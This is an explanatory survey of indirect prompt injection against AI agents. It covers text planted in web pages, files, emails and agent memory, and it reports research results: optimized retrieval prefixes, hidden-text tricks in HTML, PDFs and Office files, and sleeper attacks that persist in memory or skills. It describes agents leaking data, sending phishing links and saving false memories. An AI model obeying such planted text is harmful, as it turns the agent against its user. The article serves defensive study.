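# Dormant adversarial prompts in the documents and web pages that AI agents read

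## What is a dormant adversarial prompt?

A dormant adversarial prompt is text that someone plants in a web page, file, email or other outside source so that an AI agent will later read it and follow it. The text can sit unread for months, and it has no effect until an agent reads it. Sometimes it has no effect even then, until a later request or condition triggers it. An agent here is a language model that calls tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a command shell, to carry out a user's request. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists several kinds of agents that use the web, including browsing systems that click through pages, the web-search features of ordinary chatbots, and small custom programs that watch a page for changes or extract product data from shop listings. All of them give text written by strangers to a model that can act on it.

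Security researchers usually call the problem "indirect prompt injection". The word "dormant" emphasizes the delay between when someone plants the text and when it takes effect.

### How an agent builds its input

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words) and produces more tokens, one after another. Tokens are its only input and output, so a program around the model has to put all the information about the agent's job into the input sequence.

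*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, builds the model's input. The program starts with system instructions, a list of available tools, and notes on what the agent may do and which folder it is working in, followed by the user's request. The model then returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to print the contents of a file. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the unchanged prompt, and sends all of it back to the model. The file's contents are then in the same input as the operator's rules and the user's request. A single user request can involve hundreds of these rounds, and the next request begins with the history of the earlier ones. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

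The context window is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output. (Engineers, including Bolin, also use the term for the maximum number of tokens that fit.) Developers label each item in the window with a role, such as system, user or tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain that the tool role should mark outside content, which the model may use but should never obey. However, these labels are part of the same stream of tokens as the text they label. They indicate that the model should treat outside content differently, but they cannot enforce it.

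Older software had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, compares prompt injection to SQL injection in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous. He points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that databases have a real fix, because a programmer can pass user input in a form that the database will never run as a command. That fix doesn't carry over to a language model, which only predicts the next token from the text so far and has no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

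### Refusals, jailbreaks and indirect injection

Pre-training on internet text gives a model many abilities, including some its developer would prefer it not to use. Developers therefore train it further on example answers and human judgements of its outputs. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and respect limits on its actions. The usual standard, as Millière (2023) states it in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, is that a harmless model should politely decline tasks that could create risks of harm, whether or not the user intends harm.

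A jailbreak is text that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the user typically writes this text and types it directly into the model's input. Users also typed the early prompt injections of 2022, which overrode the instructions of an application's developer. The attacker was therefore also the user, working mostly on their own session.

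In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) used the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that reach a model through content it reads rather than from its user or operator. To test the attack, they built a mock chat application on OpenAI's models, with tools for web search, email, an address book and a small memory, and fed it prepared content. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, through a browser sidebar that let it read whatever page the user had open. They put their instructions in the page's HTML comments, which browsers don't display on the page.

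The planted text worked on both Bing Chat and the mock email application. It got Bing Chat to promote a phishing link with a fake gift card, summarize search results incorrectly, and coax a user into revealing a real name so that the name could leak through a link. In the email application, the model forwarded the planted text to contacts in the user's address book, where other models might read it and spread it further, as a computer worm spreads. The instructions didn't need much detail. In one session they gave little more than the goal of persuading the user without raising suspicion, and the model improvised a conversation that moved from a question about tomorrow's weather to the user's job and pen name.

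The paper's evidence is a set of demonstrations. Greshake and his co-authors planted nothing on the public web, for ethical reasons, and they report no success rates because they judged open-ended conversations too hard to score. They say their prompts often worked on the first attempt. The prompts were less effective against GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, where the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much weaker inside larger programs. All of the systems tested dated from early 2023, so the paper shows that this kind of attack is possible but not how often it would work on an agent of 2026.

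Indirect prompt injection changed the threat because the attacker no longer needs access to the exchange between user and agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to place content where the agent will look, such as in a web page, an email, a document or a database record. The victim also changes. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties where there used to be two: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source with no authority to direct either of them. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) observe that when chatbots look up documents before answering, one poisoned document affects every user whose question retrieves it. The attacker may have placed the document there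 well in advance, and a check on what users type will not detect it.

### Refusal override and task hijacking

Planted text can do two rather different things to an agent, and the literature's vocabulary tends to blur them.

One is refusal override, in which the ingested text makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Greshake and colleagues report in a footnote that, at the time of their tests, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak but followed the same kind of text when it came from a page it was reading. A separate filter still erased flagrant answers halfway through, such as a reply to a question about making a bomb, but the model stayed in its unrestricted character for later questions.

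The other is task hijacking, in which text the agent reads makes it pursue the aim of whoever planted the text, either instead of the user's aim or alongside it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. The system is meant to approve candidates, so the only problem is that the instruction came from the candidate rather than the recruiter.

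*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines **O** as the set of objectives that an agent is allowed to pursue. Safety training tries to teach the model roughly where the limits of **O** are. A jailbreak is a request whose objective *o* falls outside the set, *o* ∉ **O**. The CV's hidden line has an objective well inside **O**, but it is not the recruiter's. The framework draws this contrast for text that users type themselves, but it also applies fairly well to planted text. An agent could therefore refuse every known jailbreak and still be easy to hijack, because the hijacker need not ask for anything the model has learned to refuse.

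Results from Ye and colleagues also support this. They tested six OpenAI models that scored almost perfectly on standard safety tests. Harmful requests, whether plain or wrapped in standard jailbreaks, succeeded against these models 0 to 4% of the time. In a separate experiment, the models had to summarise a web page that hid an ordinary injected command to upload a file of secrets. Most followed the command in 0 to 2% of runs, but gpt-oss-20b followed it in 26%. The comparison isn't clean, because the experiments measured different outcomes and also used different channels, with the harmful requests coming from the user and the command from a web page. Even so, anyone who judged gpt-oss-20b only by its results on harmful requests would have badly underestimated how often it follows injected commands.

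Most experiments with planted text appear to measure task hijacking, though this is an impression rather than a count. The focus comes from the early papers, which, according to *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026), defined prompt injection as goal hijacking, meaning that the injected text displaces the original instructions. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the planted text achieves its stated aim, so the rate means little unless the reader knows that aim. Ahmed and colleagues criticize pooled rates for combining attacks that work in quite different ways, and they report their own rates separately by the attacker's goal. If planted text gets an agent to leak a file in 2% of runs, we still don't know how often similar text would get the same agent to explain how to build a weapon. Finding out would take a separate experiment, and its result wouldn't tell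 us how often the agent leaks files.

A real attack can involve both. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that an injection that hijacks an agent may then lead it to use its tools unsafely, including by taking steps it might have refused if the user had openly asked for them.

### Five stages, from planting to action

In a harmless invented example, a dormant adversarial prompt is planted, stored, retrieved, read and acted on. The example shows at which of these five stages the text starts to matter.

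In March, a volunteer at a small-town museum edits the visitor page and plants a sentence below the opening hours, in white letters on a white background. In it, she asks AI assistants to mention the stone frog in the courtyard in whatever they write.

The sentence then sits in storage for seven months and has no effect. The web server keeps the page, and a search engine copies it into an index. Several hundred people check the opening hours on the page, and none of them sees a frog.

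In October a teacher asks an agent to compare three museums for a class trip. The agent calls its search tool, which picks out the museum's page. This step is called retrieval, and it may well involve a neural network. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an embedding model turns the query and every stored document into lists of numbers, and the system returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. The embedding model processes the frog sentence along with the rest of the page, but the sentence can only change the page's ranking, because an embedding model produces numbers and doesn't carry out requests. If the teacher had asked about swimming pools, the page, including the frog sentence, would have stayed in the index.

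At the fourth stage, ingestion, the agent's program adds the page's text to the context window. Tokens have no colour, so the white text looks the same as the rest. The hidden sentence can now have an effect as an instruction for the first time, because it is in the same sequence as the teacher's request and whatever the model produces next can depend on it. The model may still treat the sentence as page content and write an ordinary comparison.

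The model may instead act on the instruction, and the teacher then gets a sensible table of prices and travel times with an odd remark about a frog. The harm at this fifth stage depends on what the agent can do. If it has only a search tool, the worst outcome is a strange or misleading answer. If it has an email account or a command shell, it could send a message or delete a file, and David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Some agents also save what they read to a memory that outlasts the request, so the frog remark might reappear weeks later in an unrelated conversation.

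### How it differs from a backdoor

Dormant adversarial prompts are easy to confuse with backdoors, which can also stay inactive for months until a trigger activates them. An attacker creates a backdoor by tampering with a model's training data, or with the model itself, so that the finished weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine the model's behaviour) produce a chosen response to a chosen signal. NIST places backdoor attacks in the training stage and indirect prompt injection in the deployment stage, when the model is already in use.

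The museum's sentence doesn't change a model's weights. Millière explains that a model's parameters are frozen once training ends, and that whatever it picks up from its prompt is transient. If the volunteer deletes the sentence and no copy survives in an index or in an agent's memory, the threat is gone. A backdoor is part of the model, so cleaning up web pages won't remove it. But a backdoor affects only the model that carries it and models derived from that one, while the frog sentence can reach any company's agent that opens the page. Planting the sentence also takes far less effort. Greshake and colleagues noticed the resemblance to backdoors, and added that injection takes less technical skill and almost no control over the model or knowledge of it.

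However, developers gather training text from the public web, so a later model might train on the museum's page as well as read it. If an attacker had written the page to influence that training, NIST would class the attempt as data poisoning.

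## How does planted text reach an agent after lying unread?

The museum's frog sentence could reach the teacher's agent only if a retrieval system picked the museum's page out of its index and a text extractor then turned that page into plain text without losing the sentence. If planted text fails at either step, the agent never reads it, however persuasive its instructions are.

### How a retrieval system chooses passages

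Before anyone asks a question, a program splits long documents into passages, because an embedding model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Contriever, one of the embedding models that Chang and colleagues tested, has a limit of 512 tokens. The model converts each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. The list has a fixed length (768 numbers for Contriever), and passages on similar subjects tend to get vectors that point in similar directions.

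When a query arrives, the system compares its vector **q** with each passage's vector **d**, most often by cosine similarity:

sim(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of their lengths makes the result depend only on the angle between them, and it always lies between −1 and 1. For example, with vectors of two numbers, a query at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) would have a similarity of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 with the same query.

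The system ranks the passages by score and puts the top *k* into the context window. Chang and colleagues used *k* = 5, so a planted passage had to score higher than the fifth-best ordinary passage for a query, or the agent would not read it.

How the page is split can also matter. If the museum's page is long, the opening hours and the sentence about the stone frog may land in different passages. The frog sentence would then be less likely to be retrieved, because on its own it has little to do with class trips.

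### The retrieval barrier

Chang and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments skipped this competition. Some put the planted text in the newest email and had the user ask about that email. Others built a corpus with a single malicious text, or relied on the user's query containing specially chosen tokens. According to *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a test environment for pages written to appear in AI-generated answers, earlier evaluations of search optimization also mostly assumed that the target page would stay in the model's context. Such tests can show what a model does with a text it receives, but not how often it would receive that text.

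Chang and colleagues tested planted documents in eleven document collections from BEIR, a standard set of retrieval tests. The collections cover subjects including finance, medicine and fact-checking, and range from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each collection, the researchers chose 100 queries, added one planted document per query, and checked whether it ranked among the top five results.

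Without special preparation, the planted document never reached the top five in any of the eleven collections. This isn't very surprising, since an instruction to ignore everything else doesn't look much like an answer to a question about pensions, for example.

The researchers then put a short fragment in front of the planted text, only to raise its similarity to a chosen query. A program found the fragment by trial and error, using only the access to the embedding model that any paying customer has. On seven of the collections, five to ten tokens were enough to get the document into the top five nearly every time. On the two hardest, about fifteen tokens typically raised the rate above 80%. With commercial embedding models, a fragment cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per target query.

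The attack's success depended on how well the ordinary documents already matched the query, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, one of the two hard collections, the fifth-best ordinary document had a similarity of about 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. Planted text should therefore be easier to get retrieved for a question that few documents answer well.

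Chang and colleagues also tested the whole path from query to action. They used a public research corpus of emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. They wrote ten questions that one employee might ask about their own mail and planted one email for each. Agents often rewrote the question before searching, sometimes heavily, but the planted emails still reached the top five results in almost every run.

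What the agents did next varied enormously. With GPT-4o as the model, a single agent sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92 to 98% of runs. The same model ran a script that stole private login keys in only 2 to 4% of runs. When several GPT-4o agents worked as a team, the figure for the script rose to between 72 and 80%. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code trusted it because it came from a teammate, and that this agent never saw the email or the user's question. (The abstract gives the top figure as "over 80%", but the results table has 0.80.)

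GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these action rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The retrieval results probably hold up better because they don't depend on the model that acts. But they apply to an attacker who knows roughly what the user will ask and which embedding model the system uses. A fragment prepared on one small open model reached the top five only 10% of the time on an OpenAI model, while fragments prepared on the OpenAI model averaged 74% across the others. The study also left out keyword matching and re-ranking by a second model, two common additions to embedding search, either of which might keep the planted text out. The retrieval rate for real attackers could therefore be almost anywhere from zero, as with unprepared text, to nearly 100%.

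### Getting into search results

On the open web, attackers can get planted text to an agent by manipulating search rankings. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a page and tries to get it into the search results that the agent reads while answering. Website owners have used search engine optimization to reach human readers this way for decades. These older methods may work better than rewriting a page to appeal to the model. In *C-SEO Bench*, a benchmark of ways to gain visibility in AI answers, most such rewriting techniques were largely ineffective. Traditional optimization, which moves the source up the list that the model receives, did significantly better.

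Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, describe search engines built around language models as resilient to deceptive search engine optimization. But paid promotion already gets through. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, traced between 4.5% and 20% of the retrievable pages that nine assistants cited to a single network of promotional accounts.

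A planter can also avoid the ranking problem by adding text to a page that already ranks well, as the museum volunteer did. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that research agents keep returning to the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages on many common topics. In their tests, adding as few as 13 words to one such page could be enough for agents to retrieve them in 57 to 76% of runs on a topic and cite them in 38 to 51% of reports. The added words promoted a product or company and gave the agent no commands, so the citation figures aren't rates of hijacking. The retrieval figures are more relevant here, since the page ranked well mostly because of what other people had written on it.

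### What a person sees and what the extractor passes on

Most applications extract the text from a page or file once they have it. They could instead give an image of each page to a model that reads images, but *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) puts the cost of text extraction at roughly a hundredth of that. A document store usually extracts the text before embedding it, so anything lost during extraction never enters the index.

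A browser applies a page's styling rules, which can make text white, tiny or invisible, but a typical extractor keeps the text in the HTML and ignores the styling. *PhantomLint* (2025), a tool for finding hidden prompts, covers several other ways to hide text, such as making it fully transparent, putting an image over it or placing it outside the visible area of a PDF page.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this in a small single-author study on a home system of agents. In September 2026 Saxton briefly published a fake council page about bin collections containing six instructions for any AI that read it. One was to email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address, and another was to say that a £52 subscription was free. Four of the six reached the model. Three of these were hidden, in a block concealed by the page's styling, in white text on a white background,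 and in a one-pixel element. The fourth was a note to AI assistants in plain view. The extractor dropped the other two hidden instructions, which were in an HTML comment and the description attached to an image.

Another extractor might have produced a different count. The instructions that Greshake and colleagues put in HTML comments did reach Bing Chat in 2023. GitHub's website doesn't show HTML comments, but they stay in the raw text that a coding agent receives. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found hidden text, malicious or not, in 3.4% of 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments.

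Saxton asked about the bins by three routes, one of them an agent with a command shell and email. Each time the model gave the correct prices, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. This is encouraging but weak evidence. With four instructions on three routes, the model had twelve chances to fail. Even if those chances were independent, a model that followed one such instruction in ten would still pass all twelve about 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28).

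PDFs store what a viewer draws separately from the text that software extracts, so a file can show one letter on the page and list a different one for search and copying. This separation has good uses, such as helping screen readers. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make the two versions differ. They tested these methods on seven commercial AI services in March 2026, and each service let through between 12 and 21. A method counted if it worked at least once in ten attempts, but most of those that worked did so at least eight times. Exposure depended mainly on the software that prepared the document and much less on which model read it. One web service seemed safe with short PDFs but let hidden content through in longer ones, perhaps because it switched from page images to extracted text.

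The planted strings in that study were false claims and altered answers, not commands. Another small single-author test, Howard's *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (2026), also included requests. Howard gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five printed questions and asked for a worked answer sheet. A second version looked identical on the page but had extra text in its hidden layer, including a sixth problem, a request for the model's name and version, and a request involving a cryptographic signature. Both assistants solved the sixth problem and remarked that it wasn't on the printed page, but neither visibly complied with the two requests.

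Howard ran each version once per assistant, so the test gives no failure rate. It does show that the line between following planted text and ignoring it can be blurred. Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes to AI as document content, and then did the extra work anyway. A hidden quadratic equation is harmless, but an assistant might treat a hidden extra line on an invoice the same way.

Li examined how ten widely used extractors handle Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and found 19 places where at least one extracted text that readers wouldn't see in the normal view and 12 where visible text went missing. Li then hid a false security certification and a false vendor approval in a compliance report and gave it to eight assistants and coding agents, ten times each. Gemini, Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI repeated a hidden claim without comment every time.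 Claude Code did so twice, and ChatGPT and Google's Antigravity never did. A score of zero could mean either that the extractor dropped the text or that the model noticed something odd.

Hidden text alone is poor evidence of an attack. In Li's sample of real files, 7% of Word documents contained hidden text, and 71% of presentations had speaker notes, which an audience doesn't see but many text extractors read. Some filters are meant to deal with this by comparing the displayed page with the extracted text.

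### From planting to harm in four rates

A simple calculation puts these steps together. Suppose that 1,000 users send requests on the planted page's subject. Let *r* be the share of runs in which the system retrieves the planted passage, *x* the share of those in which the text survives extraction, *f* the share of those in which the model follows it, and *a* the share of those in which the system permits the resulting action. The share of runs that end in harm is then

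*r* × *x* × *f* × *a* = 0.30 × 0.67 × 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 0.01,

or about ten runs in 1,000.

These rates are assumptions. Only the second is supported by any measurement, and it matches the four out of six in Saxton's test. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a similar figure from a larger simulation, in which 71.9% of comments planted in web pages survived extraction. However, that extractor prepares training data, and the comments weren't hidden.

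| Step | Assumed rate | Runs left of 1,000 | Defences that lower the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system retrieves the passage | 0.30 | 300 | Limits on who can add documents; quarantine of suspicious search results |
| The text survives extraction | 0.67 | 201 | Extractors that keep only what a person would see; filters that remove instructions |
| The model follows the text | 0.10 | 20 | Training the model to ignore commands in outside content |
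| The system permits the action | 0.50 | 10 | Narrow tool permissions; asking the user to confirm |

Because the rates multiply, halving any one of them halves the number of harmful runs, to about five. If an attacker uses a prepared fragment to raise the retrieval rate from 0.30 to nearly 1, the same page causes about 34 harmful runs. Defences at retrieval can be fragile. When Chang and colleagues reworded users' queries to make the planted text harder to retrieve, its retrieval rate fell by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and it recovered fully once they prepared the text against several wordings at once.

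Individual pages also differ from these averages, because an extractor usually either keeps a given piece of hidden text every time or drops it every time. For any one page, the second rate is therefore closer to 1 or 0 than to 0.67, and the total is about fifteen harmful runs or none.

A defence can also work at its own step without measurably reducing harm. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and Qian (2026) built a filter that quarantines suspicious pages before they reach the model. In a follow-up with 104 cases, it removed planted pages from the context. But they could confirm no hijacks even without the filter, so they couldn't estimate how much harm it prevents. In the calculation, *f* was about zero, so lowering *r* made no difference to the product.

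Saxton's system has a safeguard at the last step. Once any part of the system has read a web page, a separate program blocks that part from writing files, sending messages or running commands for the rest of the run. The program never had to block anything in the test, but the safeguard would hold even if *f* were 1.

The calculation assumes that nothing carries over from one request to the next. If an agent saves the planted text to its memory, it may read the text there during later requests, even if the original page doesn't appear in the search results again.

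## How can planted text persist in an agent's memory and act later?

In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the three places that make up an agent's persistent state, where it can keep planted text between requests.

The session context is the conversation so far. A memory is a separate store of notes that the agent can write in one conversation and look up in another. A skill is a guide to a type of task, such as finding places on a map, and the agent consults it whenever such a task comes up.

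The frog sentence would stay in the session context until the teacher started a new conversation. If the agent saved it as a memory note, it could reappear months later. If the agent added it to a skill for planning school trips, the agent would read it before every trip, along with the directions it normally follows.

### Planting and triggering

Li and colleagues use the word interaction for everything the agent does in response to one user request. Interaction *t* starts with the user's request *x*ₜ and the agent's current state *s*ₜ. The agent then makes a series of tool calls and receives their results, written together as *g*ₜ. The history of the interaction is *h*ₜ = (*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *g*ₜ), and when the interaction ends, the system updates its state:

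*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ)

The function *f* stands for whatever the system does to keep information, such as extending the conversation, saving a note or editing a skill. A planted web page enters through *g*ₜ, because the page is the result of a tool call. If *f* carries the planted text into *s*ₜ₊₁, that text is already present when the agent starts its next interaction.

Let *U*(*h*) be 1 if the planter achieves their aim during interaction *h* and 0 if they don't. Nothing harmful happens when the text is planted, so *U*(*h*ₜ) = 0. When a request triggers the attack *k* interactions later, the agent acts on the stored text and *U*(*h*ₜ₊ₖ) = 1. Li and colleagues call this combination a sleeper attack. Under their definition, the trigger can be the next request or one made a year later.

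The delay makes the attack harder to notice. Every page and file the agent opens during the later interaction may be clean, so a check on incoming content would find nothing. The later request may also be unrelated to the earlier one, so the user has no reason to expect trouble and the harm is difficult to trace to its source.

### Orders, questions and false facts

Planted text can exploit an agent's state in several ways. A latent instruction is one that the agent stores and carries out during a later request. Li and colleagues also tested a variant for attackers who lack a detail the instruction needs, such as an account number. In this variant, the agent asks the user for the missing detail before it acts. A corrupted fact replaces a saved detail, such as a default address, and contains no instruction. The harm occurs when the user asks the agent to use that detail.

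An agent can obtain missing information by asking the user for it, as happened in one simulated run. Qwen3.5-Plus, a model from Alibaba, had kept a planted note in its skill for finding locations. When the user later asked for coffee shops, the agent first asked for the identifier of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator. The user supplied both, and the agent added the collaborator to the repository before returning the coffee shops. The same model never tried to add a collaborator in matching runs, where the planted text called for immediate action or stayed only in the conversation history.

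A careful user might question why an agent needs a repository identifier to find coffee, but a corrupted fact is much harder to notice. In another simulated run, a user asked Qwen3.5-Flash to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent chose the right tool but deleted the wrong product, because it took the product number from a detail the attacker had planted in the conversation. The user had asked for a deletion, so the model saw no unauthorized request to refuse.

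### How often delayed attacks succeed

Li and colleagues wrote 474 attack cases and ran each in four ways, for a total of 1,896 test instances. In the direct version, the planted text was meant to take effect within the same interaction. In the other three, it had to persist in the session context, a memory or a skill until the user's next request. The harms included unauthorized payments, stolen credentials and unsafe commands to household devices. A language model simulated the tools' outputs, so the attacks did not affect real accounts or devices.

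The researchers found language models too unreliable to judge these long runs, so they wrote rules for each case. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful steps in the right order and used the right values, such as the attacker's email address. An independent audit of 100 cases found 97% agreement on whether the attack had succeeded.

The average attack success rates for the seven models were:

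| Planted text | Direct | Session | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Missing information | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Storing the text raised the attack success rate in every row. Averaged over the three kinds of state, latent instructions succeeded 33% of the time and corrupted facts succeeded 56% of the time. The paper's averages are lower because they include the direct tests. Six of the seven models also completed all of the user's requests in more than 60% of runs, so a user could easily receive a good answer and suspect nothing.

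A model's results in direct tests did not reliably predict its results in delayed ones. GPT-5.4 followed latent instructions in 3.7% of direct tests and never through the session context, but in about 35% of tests through memory and through skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 6.2% in direct tests to 92.6% through skills. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, followed them in 42% of tests through the session context and in none through skills. Tests of an agent therefore need to cover the kind of state that the agent uses.

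However, the delay probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The direct text was worded as a demand for immediate action, while the stored text was worded as unfinished business from an earlier user request. Models may find the second wording more convincing regardless of when they read it. The test agent also had instructions to review all of its memories at the start of each request, to read the relevant skills before using a tool, and to call tools without asking the user for details. An agent with those instructions will nearly always find a planted note, and little in them encourages it to question the note.

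Other choices also affect the rates. The researchers dropped cases that agents couldn't complete even when a user requested the harmful action directly, so the results leave out attacks that would fail because the task was too hard. The simulated user in the missing-information tests was cooperative, and agents obtained every detail they needed in 50.9% of those runs. Real users might refuse more often. But each combination of strategy and state used one fixed template for all models, and an attacker who adapted the text to a particular agent might do better.

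### Later sessions and longer delays

Planted text can stay in an agent's memory even when the attack fails at the first trigger. Across the seven models, agents saved something to memory in 84.1% of the latent-instruction runs that used memory, but achieved the planter's aim in only 32.4%. In most of the runs where the attack failed, a note remained in memory.

For the two Qwen3.5 models, Li and colleagues opened a new session after such failures and gave the agent another chance to act on its notes, without planting anything new. Among runs of Qwen3.5-Plus in which the agent had saved a latent instruction to memory, the success rate rose from 41.0% after the first trigger to 85.6% after the second, so the second trigger worked in about three quarters of the cases where the first had failed. Perhaps the model treated the note as more reliable once the page it came from was no longer in the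 conversation. For latent instructions in skills, the rate hardly changed, from 27.2% to 28.6%.

The researchers also tested gaps of up to 20 interactions between planting and trigger, though only for corrupted facts. The success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% through the session context, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% through skills. This is probably because an old detail is easier to miss as the conversation grows, whereas the agent opens the same skill each time a task calls for it.

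To check that the effect didn't depend on simulated tools, the researchers repeated the attack in OpenCode, a working coding agent, using real files, databases and web requests in isolated test folders. Over 150 tasks per model, the attack succeeded in 40.0% of runs with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen followed latent instructions more often (46% of runs against 18%), while DeepSeek was more vulnerable to corrupted facts (74% against 60%). These results confirm that real software can behave this way, but they don't show how often it would in ordinary use, because the tasks and the user were still artificial. In a smaller set of the simulated tests, a monitor that checked both tool results and memory updates roughly halved the attack's success rate.

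### False memories about the user

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied assistants that remember facts and preferences about their users. The attacker controls only a document that the user later gives to the assistant. This document contains text meant to make the assistant save a false memory, for instance that the user prefers a certain brand of drink or wants exported files sent to an outside address. The memory reads like an ordinary preference, so the assistant may later follow it while trying to be helpful.

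The researchers used one language model to write the planted text and another to criticize failed versions, until they had a template that worked with many documents and false memories. They then tested it on 700 pairs of documents and false memories, using documents that included news articles, legal filings and code. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it saved 99.8% of the false memories meant to influence conversation and 91.5% of those meant to influence an agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively.

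A simpler attack that put the false memory in a fake user review worked on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time for conversational memories, so the high rates apply to attackers who have prepared carefully. Every model's rates were also lower when a separate memory program decided what to save, and GPT-5.5's rate dropped when the researchers gave it a memory setup in the style of Claude's or Gemini's.

A saved memory must be retrieved before it can affect a later task. The memory program retrieved a false memory about actions 94 to 98% of the time when the later task was related to it, but only 13 to 18% of the time when the task was unrelated. Once the false memory was in the context window, agents acted on it in 60 to 89% of related tasks and 6 to 17% of unrelated ones. Retrieval is therefore a barrier inside an agent's memory as well as on the web. Li and colleagues' test agent reviewed all of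 its memories, which removed that barrier. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as placing every stored memory in the context window, so only the model's judgement keeps an irrelevant memory from having an effect.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages separately, by adding false memories to the store themselves. Otherwise they would have had too few cases for Claude, which saved only a handful of the memories about actions. This is a sensible design, but the 60 to 89% in the paper's abstract applies only after an agent has saved and retrieved the memory. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the three stages for related tasks multiply to

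0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.04,

or about 4%. The paper's own combined rates for related agent tasks range from 3.0 to 66.0%, depending on the model. For unrelated tasks they are between zero and 5.0%.

The researchers also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants, choosing attacks that had already succeeded. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. The choice of attacks explains why Claude did so badly here after doing so well in the main test. On the websites, the researchers tested only whether the assistants saved the memory, not whether they acted on it later.

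Some defences worked well until the attacker adapted. Automatically refined instructions against saving memories from outside documents cut the rate for conversational memories to 1.2% on GPT-5.5 and 6.2% on Kimi-K2.6. When the researchers optimized the planted text against those instructions, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%, but stayed at zero for Claude and Gemini.

The attack also left traces in the models' internal activity. The researchers trained simple classifiers on this activity, recorded from six models as they read each document. Given a random poisoned document and a random clean one, the classifiers scored the poisoned one higher 93 to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Developers can only use this method on models whose internal activity they can record.

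### Rules that survive into the next session

In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested two existing agent programs, Anthropic's Claude Code and the personal agent OpenClaw. They planted text in the middle of an ordinary quiz question, telling the agent to remember a rule for later. Each rule added an unwanted step to a common office task. The calendar rule, for example, was to invite an outside account to every new event, which would reveal the event's details to the account's owner.

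The researchers prepared 360 documents as plain text, images and PDFs. Claude Code saved the rule in 66.9% of runs and OpenClaw in 73.7%. The rates were highest for plain text, at 91% for Claude Code and 99% for OpenClaw, compared with 48% and 55% for images. The researchers suggest that agents are more likely to treat a file as untrusted when they have to open it with a separate tool.

In a new session, the user asked for a task that matched the rule, such as creating a calendar event. The agent leaked information in 81.7% of these tests on Claude Code and 55.5% on OpenClaw. Claude Code had saved the rule in only 66.9% of runs, so the later tests must have started mostly or entirely from memories that already contained the rule. If so, the chance that a given document would lead to a later leak is closer to 0.669 × 0.817 ≈ 55% for Claude Code and 0.737 × 0.555 ≈ 41% for OpenClaw.

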